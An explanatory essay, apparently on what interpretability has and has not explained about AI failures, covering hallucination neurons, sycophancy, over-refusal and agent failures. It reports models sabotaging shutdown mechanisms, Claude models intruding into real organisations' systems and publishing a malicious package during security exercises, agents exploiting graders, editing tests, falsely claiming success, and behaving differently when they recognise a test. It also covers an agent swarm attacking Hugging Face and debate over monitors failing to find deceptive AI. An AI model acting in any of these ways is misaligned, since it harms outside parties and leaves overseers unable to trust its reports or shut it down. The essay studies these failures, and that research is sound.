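In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons associated with false answers. They had six open models answer trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output during the answer. They then trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in 1,000.

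In Gemma-3-27B, this classifier was right 83.6 per cent of the time on trivia, compared with 65.2 per cent for one that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as the maker of a fictional medicine called "volor pri octacap", the scores were 95.9 and 58.2 per cent. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 43.1 per cent on the same kind of question, below the 50.6 per cent for random neurons.

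Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. The changes were fairly small, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. If those are percentage points per unit of the factor, switching the neurons off would reduce compliance by only two or three points.

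Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. In Gemma 3 4B, nine of 348,160 neurons detected hallucinations on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.81, and eight did so on biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.97. Detection was weaker on general questions from the web, with an AUROC of 0.63.

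Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so more than half of the drop did not depend on which neurons the researchers chose. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, the trivia neurons' causal contribution to failure is about −2 per cent.

Cavus and colleagues treat this as support for a causal effect, because the difference from the intact model was statistically significant. But accuracy fell, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. The scoring also counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that stopped guessing and declined more often would have lost accuracy too. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether invented answers became more or less common.

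Of the 22 neurons that the classifiers picked in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with neurons that the classifiers had left out. When two neurons are correlated, this kind of classifier tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily. No neuron was picked for all three sets. The "hallucination neurons" are therefore more likely a small sample from a larger group than the place where the model makes things up. If the rest of the group can perform the same function, switching off the sample will achieve little.

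### Training a model with probes

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used internal signals to train a model to invent less. They work at Goodfire, and the results below are the company's own figures. The procedure had four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked the factual claims in long answers by the open model Gemma 3 12B.
2. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to find factual claims and predict which ones Gemini would reject.
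3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely, adjusted Gemma's weights.

A model trained against a monitor may learn to fool it. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose activations the training could not change.

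They report that the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. If the original model made 100 false claims, the system would leave 42. Ten of the 58 would disappear because the trained model made fewer false claims by itself, and another 35 because inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing reduced false claims in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves would resolve the other 13.

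A developer who used only the trained model, without the probes that monitor it, would get the 10 per cent reduction. The original Gemma, without this training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31 per cent when used with the monitor and inserted corrections. The 58 per cent reduction also requires generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them, which adds computation to every answer.

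The main advantage was cheap training. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search. The probes were also better than Gemma at judging corrections. When the system chose among 256 candidates, it succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often using the probes than using Gemma's written scores. Gemma's activations evidently contained information that was missing from its written scores. A small text classifier trained on the same Gemini labels would be a closer comparison, because it would show whether the probes' advantage came from the activations or just from the labels.

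The side effects seem modest. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent, and nine other test scores changed by a point or less. With inserted corrections, answers contained about 59 factual claims instead of 64, so fewer claims may account for a little of the improvement. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text break down. The monitor caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's false claims. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final marks, which could make the result look better than it is, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

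The system's probes only need to detect when Gemma invents a fact, so they would work equally well if the account of familiar names turned out to be the wrong explanation of why it does so.

### Flattery and undue agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

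OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released the update because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users had liked it.

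OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to add flattery tests to its launch process. The company gave no figure for how often the model had flattered people, and its launch tests at the time did not track this. Its explanation draws on training changes, test results and user feedback, and does not mention any analysis of the model's internals.

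Researchers' internal tools for flattery include persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes a typical method, in which researchers write five pairs of opposing instructions for a trait, collect answers to 20 questions under each, and keep another 20 questions for testing. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines a flattering persona, which puts user satisfaction first by emphasising praise and agreement, and a hallucinating persona, which fabricates details to seem knowledgeable. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf persona vectors rival vectors aimed specifically at sycophancy, the field's term for flattery and undue agreement. If so, developers may not need a specialised tool.

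A persona vector might have revealed the April problem before launch, if the new model's activations had moved towards the flattering persona. OpenAI did not measure flattery before launch, but it could have found the problem without a vector by asking the model for feedback on some bad business plans and scoring the replies. A vector would be more useful for monitoring millions of conversations after launch, because reading one direction takes much less compute than having a second model judge every reply.

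Internal analysis has revealed more about undue agreement. Anthropic gave Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint, and found that the model sometimes constructed a plausible argument for the user's answer instead of following logical steps. Someone reading only the written argument might have mistaken it for real working. The neurons that Gao and colleagues identified also suggest that giving in to a user and inventing a fact may share a cause, though amplifying those neurons did not steadily increase undue agreement in the smallest model.

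### Needless refusals

A chatbot may needlessly refuse a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, or decline a question it could have answered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests and handles harmful ones more safely. OpenAI shows this comparison in a chart but doesn't give an everyday refusal rate. The safety tests in the same section use deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic.

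Lindsey and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model would write an advertisement for either product alone. The researchers propose that a model learns about many separate dangers from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal. Across 200 harmful prompts, they found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals.

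This explains a justified refusal. A needless refusal could come from the same circuit if a feature for some danger activated on harmless text, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. Researchers could check this by collecting needless refusals and switching off the danger features in each. Subtracting a general refusal vector would not solve the problem, because it would also make the model comply with harmful requests.

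The entity experiments provide more direct evidence about the other kind of needless refusal, because adding the "unknown" feature made a model decline a question it could normally answer. However, researchers induced that failure artificially and did not measure how often the feature causes it in ordinary use. OpenAI does not attribute Astra's improvement to a discovery about model internals.

### Counting and arithmetic

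Error rates for arithmetic depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Google reported that Gemma 3 12B correctly answered 94.4 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but Prasad and colleagues measured 72.3 per cent for the same model in 2026. The error rate was therefore about 6 per cent in Google's test and about 28 per cent in the other. Some of those errors are misreadings of the problem rather than faulty sums.

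Researchers understand the internal mechanism for simple addition fairly well. They have found a trigonometric method in several open models and something like a memorised addition table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues identified a feature in Haiku for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which promotes an answer ending in 5. It activates for 36 + 59, and when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. Other features estimate the size of the answer.

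This suggests how the model might get a sum wrong. If its estimate of the size were off by ten, it would answer 85 or 105 instead of 95, and the last digit would still be correct. Researchers could test this by checking whether wrong sums have the correct last digit unusually often. The circuit study explains a correct sum, so it doesn't show how much this mechanism contributes to errors.

Letter-counting mistakes have a cause outside the network. A model asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" receives the word as one or more tokens rather than ten separate letters. Spelling the word out first makes the letters available, and a short program can count them exactly. Neither remedy requires knowledge of features or circuits, and the same is true of using a calculator for sums.

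### What made deployed models better

Developers trained models to decline to guess before researchers traced the circuit involved. Ferrando and colleagues point out that Google's report on Gemma 2 credits training examples that encourage refusals with improving factual accuracy. Anthropic likewise trained Claude not to guess when acting as an assistant. The circuit study later explained how this training worked and why it failed on questions about someone like Karpathy.

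OpenAI's figures show how much ordinary product development can reduce false claims. The share of false claims fell by 65 per cent between o3 and GPT-5 thinking, slightly more than the reduction Goodfire reports for its complete system, though the models and tests were too different for a strict comparison. OpenAI's chart doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of better searching. Access to search alone cannot explain the improvement, because all four models had it and GPT-4o still made a major false claim in about a fifth of its replies.

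Search can supply knowledge that a model lacks, which steering cannot do. If a model doesn't know any of Karpathy's papers, suppressing its "known entity" features can at best make it admit this, whereas a search can find a real paper. Training can also change the incentive to guess. According to research cited by Gao and colleagues, models invent answers partly because training rewards confident answers and does little to encourage expressions of uncertainty.

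Orgad and colleagues, who defend practical interpretability, acknowledge that developers still align models through fine-tuning and data curation. They argue that hallucination persists as models grow, and that interpretability could explain why. Hallucination has persisted, but the fall from 22.0 to 4.8 per cent of replies shows that developers can reduce it substantially without publishing such an explanation. Companies don't disclose everything they do, so internal analysis may still have helped.

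Researchers could test whether the entity findings add anything to these methods by fine-tuning two copies of a model. They would train the first on examples about familiar people whose lesser-known details the model gets wrong, and the second on the same number of ordinary examples of declining to answer. If the first copy invented less than the second and answered just as many questions correctly, knowledge of the mechanism would have improved the fix that developers already use.

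## Explaining the failures of AI agents

Many people now use models as agents, which work through a task over many steps instead of giving a single reply. An agent uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. According to Google DeepMind, most existing interpretability techniques struggle with agentic behaviour, complex environments and long written reasoning.

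### Why agents are hard to interpret

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random. A different token early in a run can lead an agent to open a different file or web page. If an agent makes 200 decisions and would repeat each one 99 per cent of the time, it will repeat the whole sequence in about 13 per cent of runs (0.99²⁰⁰). An explanation of one run may therefore not apply to the next.

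Agents also write long passages of reasoning and then use them as input. A circuit traced for one token can show how the model used its earlier text, but not why it wrote that text. To find out, a researcher might have to trace thousands of earlier tokens.

Tools also make patching harder, because patching works best on two inputs that differ in only one respect. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that agents rarely provide such pairs. Once two runs take different actions, they receive different pages, and everything that follows differs too.

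Agents also produce far more activity to examine. An SAE analyses one token at a time, so if 50 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token message produces 50,000 feature activations. Many of these concern grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained instead on the average activity over a whole message. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a message 77 per cent of the time. However, the judge could use them to pick a message out of a group of ten with only 74 per cent accuracy, against 95 per cent with the ordinary features. The averaged SAE also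 describes only one message, and an agent's mistake may have begun many messages earlier.

### When the cause comes long before the mistake

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a billing program. At step 3 the agent opens an old copy of the program in a backup folder. It edits that copy and runs the tests there, and they all pass. At step 60 it reports, "The bug is fixed and all tests pass," but the program that customers use is unchanged.

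An attribution graph for the word "pass" would probably lead back to the test results. That explanation would be correct, because the tests did pass, but the task failed because of the folder the agent chose 57 steps earlier, at step 3. A graph for the folder's name might be useful, but the researcher would first have to know to examine step 3.

Finding that step is a research problem. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that one early decision among hundreds of steps may cause a failure, and that tracing such runs by hand is too expensive. Developers can ask a strong language model to read the record and find the decisive step, but this is also expensive, and unreliable on long runs. In the billing example, a developer could test the answer by restarting the agent at step 3 with the right folder open. This would identify the cause without access to the model's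 internals.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal and colleagues studied a failure that happens in a single step, which should be easier to explain. They had the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites. At each step they gave it a list of the actions the page allowed and counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were hallucinations. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla on the car dealer CarMax's site, for instance, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

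A probe predicted these hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering with a similar probe, at the point where the model names part of the page, corrected up to 85 per cent of the hallucinations but turned 7 per cent of the valid actions into hallucinations. In 1,000 actions, that would reduce hallucinations from 326 to about 96. An action counted as corrected if it was on the list, so it may not have helped with the task.

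The researchers had less success explaining why the model invented actions. Steering became much less effective when they changed the list of actions from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, so the direction they had found partly reflected the format. Adjusting selected attention heads and neuron layers corrected at most 8.9 per cent of the hallucinations. Patching showed that the list influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list caused the hallucinations. Most of the SAE features that best separated hallucinations from valid actions had no clear connection with the behaviour.

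A developer could fix this much more simply with a few lines of code that compare each action with the list and prompt the model to try again if the action isn't on it. This check would catch every hallucination as the study defines them. An internal explanation would be more useful if it showed why the model produces a plan that the page doesn't support, but the study could not determine this.

### Gemini and the shutdown test

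Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained a different agent failure without using the model's internals. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had given models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. This could be evidence that the model tries to preserve itself, but Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested a simpler explanation, that the model had two conflicting instructions and no way to tell which had priority.

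The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", then submit all its answers. On the third request, a notice warned that the next one would shut the model down, which would prevent it from submitting anything. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made that next request immediately. Trying to save its work first counted as non-compliance, so the lowest figure below does not mean that the model usually sabotaged the shutdown.

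| Version of the test | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Model told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Model told that shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The idea for the successful prompt came from Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever Gemini disobeyed an instruction to allow a shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. It also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs after the advance instruction. The team then stated the priority explicitly. They also told the model to keep requesting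 problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown.

The same wording worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Palisade's clarified prompts had reduced the resistance but not eliminated it, and they were less effective than the new wording in Google DeepMind's version of the test. Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. It found that behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt.

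Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini was confused about its priorities. The team did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but argued that the test was too sensitive to wording to measure one. A critic replied in the comments that this explanation misses the point, because the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal and would reason the same way about other goals that nobody had thought to cover in the prompt. Both explanations could be true. Changing the prompt stopped this behaviour in this test, but that does not show how often similar reasoning will cause problems elsewhere.

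Interpretability researchers had no obvious internal structure to target here. Some part of Gemini must have weighed the two instructions, and researchers might have found and steered it, but the developer's problem was a sentence missing from the instructions. Studying the model's internals would help more with the remaining questions, such as whether Gemini treated the shutdown as real, since its written reasoning is only partial evidence about that.

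### Claude's cybersecurity incidents

Written reasoning misled investigators in a more serious case. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Each exercise asked a model to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

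Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from its writing. It now also attributes the incidents to the models' biased reading of the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task.

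In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them security companies' scanners, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a company's database. The model could recognise signs that a system was real, but it rarely did so during the task. When Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time, they judged 79 per cent to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only three of its actions, or about 1 per cent.

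Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points with edited text. Adding signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of runs in which the model mentioned that possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Elsewhere in the run, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it was the latest message, but 40 per cent of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. This suggests that part of the cause was the model's own accumulated activity, which an analysis of a single step would not reveal.

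The white-box evidence was weaker. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into English. The model's text referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and the translation indicated that the environment was real in 44 of these (19 per cent). Another tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It detected words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Both results suggest that the model's statements expressed more confidence than its internal state did.

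However, the translations can be wrong. Interpreting the 19 per cent requires knowing how often the tool reports a real environment when the model is in a simulation. Some translations of the model's answers to later questions described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the answers themselves argued for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic considers the white-box results inconclusive on their own and has more confidence in the model's reasoning and answers, which researchers have more experience interpreting. The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from the black-box experiments.

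In a second case, an unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. Anthropic asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway. The translations showed a consistent sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210 and in none of the responses where the model stopped. If that comparison used only the 15 remaining responses, it is weak, because a sign that appears in 5 per cent of responses would be absent from a set of 15 about half the time.

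Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which Anthropic explained well by studying the model's behaviour. It attacked a company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise included it. In reruns from the transcript, it acted against the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. As with Gemini, the most useful explanation was that the model misunderstood what its instructions allowed.

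Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on. The best lead involved a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had left early versions out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 in simulated tests, and a version trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8. The exercises are therefore a promising repair, but Anthropic does not know which internal structures they change.

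### Training a model on flawed tasks

Some Anthropic researchers had already studied the causes of failures by changing how a model was trained. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-sized Claude model on 80 sets of tasks with known flaws that let a model get a high score by cheating. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved in ways it had not practised. In simulated security exercises, it attacked outside organisations to steal an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The model it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks. The two versions differ only in the training on flawed tasks, so this comparison is strong evidence that the training caused the change. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because Hacker-Opus had far more practice at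 cheating than an ordinary Claude model. Qi and colleagues call cheating in training a plausible risk factor. In Anthropic's later simulation of a similar attack, a Claude variant trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight released models never did.

The researchers' summary of the study draws on the model's actions and its written reasoning, which showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it. The summary cites no evidence from activations, but one of the researchers' conclusions is a good argument for examining a model's internals. Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader, so ordinary behavioural tests barely distinguished it from a safe model. The researchers suggest that auditors may need methods based on interpretability.

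It is unclear why the misbehaviour stayed within graded tasks. In earlier experiments, training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in general. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may not treat cheating as wrong if the cheating seems to serve an acceptable purpose, such as passing a test. The blog also reports that Hacker-Opus would help with requests it normally refused if the prompt mentioned a grade and a grader was visible. This makes the model a good subject for interpretability research. Researchers could look for a direction in its activations that distinguishes graded from ungraded tasks, remove it, and see whether the attacks stop.

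### How agents most often fail

Incidents as serious as Claude's are rare, and Anthropic found no others when it searched about 481 million transcripts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) studies ordinary failures, using the records of 20,574 real programming sessions. It reports 16,118 cases in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. A language model sorted these cases into types, and a case could belong to more than one type.

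| What the agent did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Gave a false report of its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| Made an error in running a command or tool | 2.9% |

About nine in ten cases led only to wasted effort and lost trust. Failures became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but ignored instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. The true share of false reports may be higher, because a developer who believes a false report doesn't object to it.

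Tests that check the result can catch false claims of success. In the simulated workplace of *AutoBuddy* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have finished 27.5 per cent of the tasks it attempted when it had not acted, and the next worst model did so in 14.8 per cent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that announce when they have finished a task. On a set of tasks involving personal apps, 75.8 per cent of their failures came with a false claim of success. The agents' confident closing messages often misled language models that judged success from the transcripts, but not a program that checked the apps' databases.

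Some agents exploit the grader instead of doing the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits failing tests instead of fixing the code. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model exploited the grader on 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems. A prompt forbidding this reduced the rate to 20.0 per cent. Because the problems were impossible, neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary work.

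Researchers have examined models' internals for few of these failures. Aghzal and colleagues describe the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings as largely unknown. The internal evidence on exploiting graders comes mainly from models that researchers trained to do so, such as the AuditBench model that wrote code to fit known tests. Ignored instructions are the most common failure in programming sessions. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests one reason for them, but it did not examine the model's internals.

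False reports may be the best opportunity for white-box methods. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48 per cent of them from the conversation. An agent that reports success because it misread a test result can produce the same transcript as one whose activations contain the information that the work is unfinished. Researchers could train a probe to separate true reports from false ones, using reports that a program has already checked and activations from just before the agent reports success. If the probe did clearly better than a classifier given only the transcript, that would suggest the model had relevant information that it left out of its report. Checking the files would catch both kinds of false report, but a developer might need to train a model that misreads results to check its work, and a model that omits what it found to report honestly.

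## Whether rare but severe failures deserve more attention than common ones

Most mistakes by programming agents only delay and frustrate developers, but an agent that breaks into another organisation's systems can do far more damage in a single run. Researchers who look inside models for deception or hidden aims often cite this potential for greater harm to justify their choice of subject. Such failures may almost never happen, but one could do more harm than a great many invented citations.

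### The break-even sum

The expected harm of a failure mode, per task, is its probability multiplied by the harm it causes when it happens. If one failure happens in 1 of 100 tasks and another in 1 of 10 million, the rare one must be 100,000 times as harmful when it happens to have the same expected harm.

If a failure is 100,000 times rarer than a common one, each occurrence must cost 100,000 times as much for the total losses to be equal. This threshold is often low in dollars because many everyday failures cost little. If the common failure wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, the rare one has to cost $100,000, and a serious data breach can cost far more. But if the common failure is a billing error that costs $1,000 to correct, the rare one has to cost $100 million.

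A researcher choosing a project also needs to know how much of each kind of harm it could prevent. If a year's work would prevent 10 per cent of the common failures but only 1 per cent of the rare ones, a rare failure has to be a million times as harmful as a common one to be the better subject. Anyone arguing for studying rare failures therefore needs some reason to think that interpretability can help prevent them.

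### The cost of a disaster that has not happened

In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), OpenAI had been giving the agents cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, and the attack was part of that effort.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over much of the internet's infrastructure as a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for the nonprofit evaluator METR, wrote that compared with the incidents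 of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

Losses this large can dominate a calculation of expected harm. Suppose the disaster would cost $200 billion and a common failure wastes a dollar in 1 of every 100 tasks. The two do equal expected harm if the disaster happens once in 20 trillion tasks, which is about once in 55 years if the world's agents carry out a billion tasks a day. The disaster would rank well above the common failure if we expected it within ten years, but well below if we expected it once in 500. Nobody can measure frequencies this low, so the ranking depends on judgement.

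How much harm a severe failure would do is also a matter of judgement. Amodei's projection assumes that the agents become more capable while their misalignment stays the same. OpenAI has since slowed some research and tightened its security and monitoring, which might leave a later swarm with fewer opportunities. But new training might make agents more willing to attack outsiders. Amodei was more tentative in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some or all of the risks might never materialise and that he did not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that current training can produce agents that attack outsiders to pass a test, but much weaker evidence about how much a more capable swarm would destroy.

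### What testing can catch

If a failure has probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer needs about 300 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 of 100 tasks, and about 30 million tests for one that occurs in 1 of 10 million. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the rarer failure.

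Testers can improve on this because they don't have to pick tasks at random. If a failure happens in one of ten runs under particular conditions, about 30 tests that recreate those conditions will probably find it. But testers first have to guess the conditions, which is hard. Records of past use can help, since a failure that happens once in 10 million transcripts should appear about 48 times in the 481 million that Anthropic searched. However, the search has to detect the failure, and it can only do so after the harm has happened.

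Tests also reveal less if the model can tell that it is being tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Tests that a model doesn't recognise could still expose bad behaviour, but testers may not know which tests those are, especially if the model recognises a test without writing that it has.

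A probe reads a model's internal activity, and a structure that responds only to an unusual trigger may produce no recognisable activity on ordinary inputs. A researcher who runs a probe on 10,000 tests without the trigger could therefore miss a rare failure, just as one who reads the model's replies could. Finding the structure while it is inactive would mean recognising it in the weights, which is much harder.

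Probes are more likely to catch a rare failure if they run on every task after release, because they are then reading the model's activity when the failure happens. Google DeepMind recommends them as a first check because they reuse calculations the model has already made and so need very little extra computation. False alarms are the main difficulty. If a probe wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each failure that happens once in 10 million tasks. A slower monitor, such as a second model that reads the transcript, could check those alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of them, people would have about ten false alarms to review.

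Steering can also make a rare failure common enough to study. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model took harmful actions only after the auditors suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. This is probably the best evidence that white-box methods can help where ordinary testing is weak, although the auditors already suspected what they needed to suppress.

A few hundred ordinary tests are enough to find a common failure and check whether a fix works. Developers have greatly reduced invented facts this way, which is a reason to reserve internal methods for failures that tests can't reach. But tests can find a failure without showing its cause. For nearly half of the false reports by programming agents, no one could identify a cause from the conversation, so internal methods may help explain common failures too.

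### Amodei's brain scan and its critics

The best-known argument for using interpretability to check for hidden dangers is in Amodei's 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei argues that training might give a model an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power. A model that deceives people will try to look harmless, so its outward behaviour is poor evidence and developers need to look inside it. He compares relying on behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

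Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan for AI models that would be highly likely to find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though Amodei himself bet that a reliable scan would take 5 to 10 years.

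As evidence, Amodei cited the game in which teams looked for a planted objective, some of them using interpretability tools. Those teams knew there was something to find, which a developer scanning a new model wouldn't know. He also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a mid-sized model, while even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent, and a hidden aim could have been among the features they hadn't found.

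Neel Nanda replied within weeks, in a personal capacity, with *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but objects that people judge those tests more strictly than they judge interpretability. SAEs and similar tools miss things, and researchers have no list of a model's true features to check them against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools can't read it.

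Nanda's most important objection is that although finding a deception circuit is informative, a researcher who finds none may have overlooked one. A commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they try to explain. The suggestion has little practical use until that figure is much higher.

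Nanda would instead use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses. Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4 per cent, but if they fail on the same cases, the second check catches nothing more. The post tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Reaching that would take five such checks with unrelated mistakes, so Nanda's doubt that developers will manage it is understandable.

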